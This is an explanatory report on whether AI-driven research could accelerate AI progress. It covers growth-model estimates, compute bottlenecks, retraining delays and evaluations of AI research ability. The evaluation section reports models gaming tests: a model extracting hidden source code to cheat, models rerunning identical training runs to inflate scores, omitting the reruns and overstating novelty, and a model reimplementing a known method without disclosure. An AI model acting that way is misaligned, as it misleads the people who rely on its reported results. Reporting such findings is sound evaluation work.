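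The separate exponents are even less certain than their ratio. In computer vision, the central estimate of λ was 1.41, with a range from 0.29 to 6.02. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. If so, the data give some evidence about whether progress would accelerate, but very little about how fast.

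Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the others because it has the best data, and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway process. However, good data on chess doesn't show that the chess estimate of r applies to AI research. A chess program is small and has one narrow goal, and its developers can measure an improvement by having two versions play each other. Language models can improve in many more ways, which could make good ideas run out more slowly, but testing those ideas takes far more compute.

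### If growth was not steady

The simple ratio can also be badly wrong, as it is for chess. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. According to the fitted exponents, 23 percent growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Actual growth was far higher, partly because of a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The ratio alone would predict that progress in an automated version of the project would accelerate, while the fitted equation implies that it would slow down.

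A field can remain away from its steady path for a long time. If research effort grows at a constant rate, the growth equation implies that the doubling time of efficiency closes half the gap to its steady value every

0.69 ÷ (λ × growth rate of R) years

For chess, half the gap closes in 0.69 ÷ (0.39 × 0.23), or 7.7 years, which is most of the eleven-year record. The ratio should work better for AI laboratories because their research inputs have grown much faster. With research effort rising about 3.2-fold a year (a growth rate of 1.15) and λ at 0.4, half the gap would close in 1.5 years.

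Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software progress in language models was constant, and they consider the evidence for this quite weak, since reasoning models may have sped it up. If developers have recently been working through a new supply of easy gains, as Stockfish's developers did after 2020, estimates of r based on recent growth rates will be too high. If progress has sped up for lasting reasons, estimates based on older averages will be too low.

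### What counts as research effort

Counting authors or papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. This technique owes much to computer vision research. Paper counts also omit the compute researchers use and the work companies don't publish.

Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted the two by their estimated shares of research spending, two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff. In natural logarithms, which growth rates require, research effort grew by

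0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year

Efficiency grows an estimated 3-fold a year, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.1. Dividing that by 1.15, the growth rate of effort, gives an r of about 0.95. This measure of effort puts language models just below the threshold, while a different measure puts them well above it.

A growth rate of 1.15 means research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency would have to grow faster than that for r to exceed 1, and estimates of its growth rate fall on both sides of this figure.

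| Annual growth in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.35 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, Ho and colleagues (2024) | 0.95 |
| 6-fold | Combined benchmark score, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 judgement, including post-training | 2.00 |

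The dispute over algorithmic efficiency therefore bears on whether software progress could sustain itself. If improvements depend on scale, the lower rows would be too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware. The first three rows may be too low because they leave out post-training. The comparison is rough, since research inputs may have grown at a different rate in the years some of these figures cover.

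Company inputs also leave out ideas from elsewhere. OpenAI draws on academic research, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the measured growth rate of research effort and so raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that outside ideas may be much less useful to a company because they often don't work at the scale of its models.

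Headcount is a poor measure of research effort even inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues note that the public figures cover all employees, including sales staff, and that no public data show how much inference compute goes to research. If a company hires its best researchers first, doubling its staff will less than double its research effort, and a calculation based on headcount will underestimate r.

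Cunningham and his co-authors recommend weighting the growth of staff, experimental compute and research inference by each one's share of spending. Alternatively, a company could subtract the rise in the prices of what it buys from the growth of its total research spending. No existing price index suits this purpose, because the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' wages do not. Companies could build one from their own accounts, which would give outsiders a better measure of r without revealing technical methods.

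A good measure of effort should at least help to predict progress. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as usually measured, has no effect on productivity. The two had risen together so closely that 66 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations. In chess, the number of tests helped to explain progress, but developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas, so part of the apparent effect of testing could be due to the ideas.

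### More copies or better researchers

The derivation assumes that doubling A doubles research effort, which is exactly true if A measures how efficiently a laboratory can run a given AI researcher. However, most estimates for AI use training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning estimate uses the number of practice attempts a system needs. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither measure exactly matches the quantity in the derivation, so the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply to these estimates.

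A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model with the same compute, but nobody knows how many additional researchers that improvement is worth. One way to allow for this is to make research effort proportional to A^c, where c measures how strongly efficiency translates into research effort. The condition for acceleration then becomes

c × r > 1

If quadrupling training efficiency speeds up research only as much as doubling the number of researchers, c is 0.5. With an r of 1.89, the product of r and c would then be 0.95, just below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. With the chess value of r, 0.83, c would have to be above 1.2.

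The value of c could be high because a smarter researcher may avoid months of useless experiments, so a small gain in intelligence could be worth a large increase in the number of researchers. But it could be low because intelligence has plausibly risen much more slowly than effective compute, in which case a given rise in efficiency adds little intelligence. Ho and Whitfill raise both possibilities and know of very little evidence on either.

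Tadepalli rejects a single exchange rate between the number of researchers and their ability. With such a rate, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore requires both the running efficiency of AI researchers and the share of tasks they can do to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the return on the efficiency side at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply r by one term for how much algorithms raise capability and another for how much capability raises research effort. They find that the product is currently too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

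### Beyond the observed range

Economists developed the growth equation for economies where research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nothing in the equation limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. If research effort suddenly rose a millionfold, a year's progress would take about 32 seconds with λ at 1, or a day and a half with λ at 0.4. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many top researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

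In an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, the level of software and the amount of research effort are complements. Adding researchers then brings little benefit until the software has improved, so a sudden increase in the workforce cannot produce an immediate leap. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data.

The value of r may also change as software improves. It will fall if researchers approach the limits of what a type of algorithm can do, and it may rise for a while if a discovery makes new improvements possible. Suppose r is 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.83 afterwards. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6 over the first four years, and then the next three doublings take 7.7, 8.8 and 10.2 months. Data from those four years would support a forecast of continuing acceleration, but it would be wrong from the next doubling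 onwards.

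## Could a shortage of compute for experiments or training stop the process?

The growth equation measures research effort by the number of researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week. If AI systems multiplied its research staff by ten, the staff could choose those experiments more carefully, write the code faster and stop failing runs earlier. Another tenfold increase would mainly lengthen the queue for chips. Because ideas get harder to find, each new gain would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

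In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he rejects much of the argument. How strong the objection is depends on whether researchers and experimental compute are complements or substitutes.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

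Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α reflects how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is negative, which puts σ below 1, and substitutes if ρ is positive. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α).

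With K fixed at 1 and ρ negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is a ceiling:

maximum pace = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
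| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a value from US manufacturing, −0.4, to argue that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

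The ceiling is also sensitive to α. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute at OpenAI, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

A ceiling would end the acceleration but could still allow a very large jump in efficiency. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and efficiency is now growing 3-fold a year. If automation suddenly raised research effort to 32 times today's level and held it there, efficiency would rise about 345-fold in the first year, 3.8-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third. If a ceiling limited effective research effort to 4 times today's level, the gains would be 10-fold, 2.8-fold and 2-fold.

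Whitfill and Wu combined the two formulas to find when acceleration would continue on fixed compute after AI systems could fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − α) × r has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

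Even in the middle case, r must exceed 2 with equal weights, and 3 with two-thirds of the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, 1.89, is below both thresholds. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 includes values above both.

### Evidence from company spending

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies changed their mix of compute and staff as relative prices changed. A company that minimises its costs should follow

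ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. With a σ of 0.5, the company would use 3.2 times as much compute per employee. With a σ of 2, it would use 100 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from GPU rental rates. Some of the wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements, and the rest from job postings and salary websites. They had no direct record of research compute, so they estimated it by dividing each company's training compute, taken from Epoch AI's database, by three. They chose that ratio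 because The Information, a technology news site, had reported it for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The result was a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had increased their use of it so much that its share of their spending rose.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In this version, the research input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

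E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimating equation then has an extra term for training compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and labor perfect complements. The cost of a frontier-scale experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if labor could not replace it.

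| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Alternative compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. However, the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even raw compute is a weak complement on that calculation. With equal weights, that value implies a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace.

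They don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. The second has a more basic weakness. Research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never varies, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. That is probably part of why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

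A wrong ratio could bias both estimates if the ratio changed over time, but would matter little if it stayed constant. Even the 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, though the two may classify spending differently. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and the model treats all researchers as equally able.

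Later authors have not settled the question. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-driven explosion cannot happen if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that fast. Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but leaves it out of the model, which covers only the compute used to run AI researchers.

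### Must experiments grow with the models?

If researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed capability, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Doubling efficiency then doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Because the production function has constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles research effort. The condition for acceleration is then again r > 1, whatever the value of σ. Davidson argues that this undermines the original objection, which assumed that one essential input stays fixed.

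If experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, because they improve the experiments and the training run alike. A laboratory could run more experiments if it stopped making its largest models more capable and used the compute it saved, but then its AI would need less compute without becoming more capable, at least for a while.

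*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some evidence on how much compute useful experiments need. To learn whether legal limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older GPUs. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, though testing some of them still took many chips. Most of this group do the same mathematics more efficiently, so they need no full training run.

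Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train leading models grew faster, so the published experiments shrank relative to frontier training runs, which supports Davidson's side.

But Barnett counted only the successful experiments that researchers reported. The count leaves out failed attempts and many of the later, larger tests that led companies to use an idea in an expensive model. Those larger tests matter most for scale-dependent improvements, which can look unimpressive in small runs. However, these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to use it sparingly, so they may have used more than they needed.

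Davidson also points out that over the ten years before he wrote, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This argument is weaker for a single company, which could have kept running as many large experiments by increasing its budget as its models grew. The number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have hidden the effect of a shortage.

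A related argument works well against the simpler version of the objection, in which raw compute is the scarce input. Compute for AI research has grown far more than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. If the two were strong complements, the number of researchers would have become the limit long ago, and more chips would have been almost useless. Instead, companies have kept buying enormous numbers of chips while competing for staff. The argument does not work against the version based on frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments per researcher has changed much less.

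Davidson's other replies concern the use of economic estimates. In most of the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without accounting for how smart or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but smarter researchers would at least waste fewer experiments.

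Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Davidson takes the explanation from Charles Jones, who suggested that companies eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. AI systems doing research might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would still have to wait for results from their chips, and they would be running on chips themselves. When the hardware is fixed, thinking can replace an experiment only if the thinking takes less compute.

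Davidson bases his estimate of ρ largely on the ceilings. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Within his range, he expects compute to matter little until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. The formula only partly supports this, because the two ends of the range give nearly the same pace with ten times the labour but already differ threefold with a thousand times.

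Overall, he tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Waiting for the next model

Even if experiments were not a bottleneck, a laboratory would still need about three months to train each new model, and the chips used for training would be unavailable for research during that time.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. His best guess is that, without retraining, efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the laboratory also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model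 with half the compute and so in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger proportional delay.

That calculation assumes training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a simple model of a laboratory that automates its research suddenly, while its training runs are still long. Half of the laboratory's compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. He measured how long the simulated laboratory takes to reach infinite efficiency, a stand-in for whatever the real limit is.

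| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run took 30 days | Months if the first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also starts from a much faster initial rate of progress, so the number of doublings doesn't explain the whole difference between the rows. With a three-month training run, Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months.

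The delay could be longer if laboratories can't shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips, or shorter if most improvements don't require a new AI model. More efficient inference, better scaffolds and further post-training can all improve an existing system, but the model of the delay doesn't include them. Chan and colleagues also mention post-training as a workaround but know of no direct evidence on how much it could help.

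### If the stock of chips keeps growing

Forecasters hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of software. Tadepalli defends this by arguing that compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods involved. That argument is weaker for a slow process. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would roughly double during the 8-month explosion in Davidson's model, but grow about 15-fold during the 27-month version with retraining.

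Growth in the world's computing power may be slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, growth in the total stock would slow towards the same rate. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled.

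AI revenue pays for part of this expansion, which creates a second feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies can use to buy chips for more experiments and larger training runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since it first reached an annual rate of $1 billion, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year.

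Revenue alone has not been enough to cover costs. Epoch AI cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's own optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors were therefore covering more than half of its costs because they expected future revenue. Their funding lets compute grow ahead of sales, but if they lost confidence, the loop could slow before it reached any technical limit.

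Spending on compute is becoming large even for the biggest companies. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of tripling would bring that to $1.35 trillion a year. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' combined capital spending on AI was on track to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026.

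A laboratory can also shift chips to experiments from other uses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading developer will devote 35 percent of its compute to research experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to running AI researchers. Even if the developer shifted all its other compute to experiments, it would not triple the compute for them, and it could do this only once.

As long as the supply of chips keeps growing, AI progress could stay fast even if experiments were the bottleneck, though it would not accelerate on its own. Suppose AI researchers become so plentiful that only the number of experiments limits progress. Research effort then grows as fast as experimental compute, and the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of compute. With an r of 0.95, the estimate from OpenAI's own inputs, and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, efficiency would rise about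 3.1-fold a year, which is close to several estimates of the current rate.

This calculation assumes that experiments stay the same size. If their size had to grow as fast as the chip supply, the additional chips would not allow more experiments, and growth in efficiency would gradually fade.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that further analysis of the existing data will add little and that researchers should run controlled experiments. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from other advantages, because in company records the teams with the most compute may also have the best people or the most promising ideas.

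AI agents would make such a trial more informative. Organisers could vary the number of agents a thousandfold while holding experimental compute fixed, then do the reverse, to observe directly how well each substitutes for the other. If additional agents soon stopped helping, ρ would be well below zero, at least for agents of that ability. The organisers would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately, since a laboratory with fixed hardware must divide it between agents and experiments.

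Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Researchers could test many new methods at several scales and check whether those that work best in small runs also work best in large ones. Repeating this with AI systems choosing the methods would show whether they extrapolate better than people do. Better extrapolation would raise x. If x kept rising, laboratories could keep increasing the number of useful experiments they run on the same chips, even if the frontier-experiment version of the objection were correct.

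A third set of experiments would vary training data and algorithms independently to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if data accounted for most of this progress, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

Testing whether small experiments predict results at the frontier is difficult in practice because it requires some training runs at the frontier. Only a few companies have enough compute for those runs, and each run takes up chips that the company could otherwise use for its next model.

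## How well can AI systems now do AI research by themselves?

In the growth equation, better software speeds up research only if AI systems can do researchers' work. The best models now usually match or beat skilled people on programming and optimisation problems that a computer can score. But models have fallen well short of human researchers when experimenters have asked them to invent a training method or answer an open research question.

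### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

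METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the model works, and models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

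The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory could run a thousand copies of such a model and still make no progress on the tasks it always fails.

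Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But it also found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a revised set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

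Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, recent doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete represent more progress than some earlier ones.

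When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tests. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

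Company data suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from models' capability scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only 18 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, which would mean the lag is increasing.

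### Inventing a training method

In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

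In much reinforcement learning, the only feedback a model gets is whether its attempt passed or failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that uses richer feedback, such as error messages. The model rereads its original attempt alongside the feedback and recalculates how probable each fragment of the attempt should have been. Training then uses these revised probabilities to correct the model, which in effect acts as its own teacher. The model doesn't have to generate a second attempt, so using the feedback takes little extra computation.

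Each agent's result was expressed as a share of the human method's gain:

share = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 40 and SDPO scored 50, for example, an agent that scored 41.5 would get 15 percent. On a generous reading, Sol got 35 percent, but its method made training much slower and some of its gain came from outside the task's rules. Comparing scores after similar training times, and counting only the gain that followed the rules, lowered Sol's result to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 got 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

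Both models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When the models struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores. If a score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Both models noted in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that the only purpose of its reruns was to get a version that happened to score higher. Sol's write-up left the reruns out, and Fable 5's referred to them only briefly. Both write-ups also presented the models' methods as more novel than they were.

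By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result. The models had trouble getting a known idea to work, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the only obstacle.

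The test covers only one training method, which is a narrow basis for judging AI research ability in general. Epoch AI also chose a method that had succeeded, whereas many human attempts at new methods fail and are never used for comparison. A score of 15 percent therefore doesn't mean that Sol is 15 percent as good as a typical researcher. Fable 5's score may also understate its underlying ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's capabilities in frontier AI research. Tests of this kind don't stay useful for long, since later models may learn the answer in training.

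### Answering unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect shifts in tabular data using an AI model built for such data. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own inference, additional GPU credits, and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

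| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the project's 11 members had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

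Problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The tabular agent tried six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach.

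More money would probably not have made these two papers good enough, since both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent. Even with an extra 24 hours, both drafts fell short of the standard the agents had been given. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Sol spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on moving from one hypothesis to another. It found a dataset with real shifts, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial ones, but it made no novel contribution either. Letting the model reason for longer helped more, as pilot runs without reasoning had produced shallower literature reviews and much worse writing.

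Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same flaws. They did not test this, and the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. The reviewers could have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

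Newer models still fall short on everyday professional work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on six models' attempts at 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and short research articles. They concluded that AI could "not yet" automate that work. In a later round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which led Epoch AI's capability index.

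### Why checkable skills may not carry over

Reinforcement learning needs a large number of attempts and a quick, reliable way to grade them. A program can time a kernel or check a mathematical answer in seconds. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then a failure could come from a bad idea, poor execution or bad luck. A developer can therefore train a model on millions of graded programming attempts but on very few graded research decisions.

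Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

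Self-improvement gets harder for the same reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its own scaffold because a benchmark showed which changes had helped. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their research scaffold using logs from the failed pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to single examples and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems.

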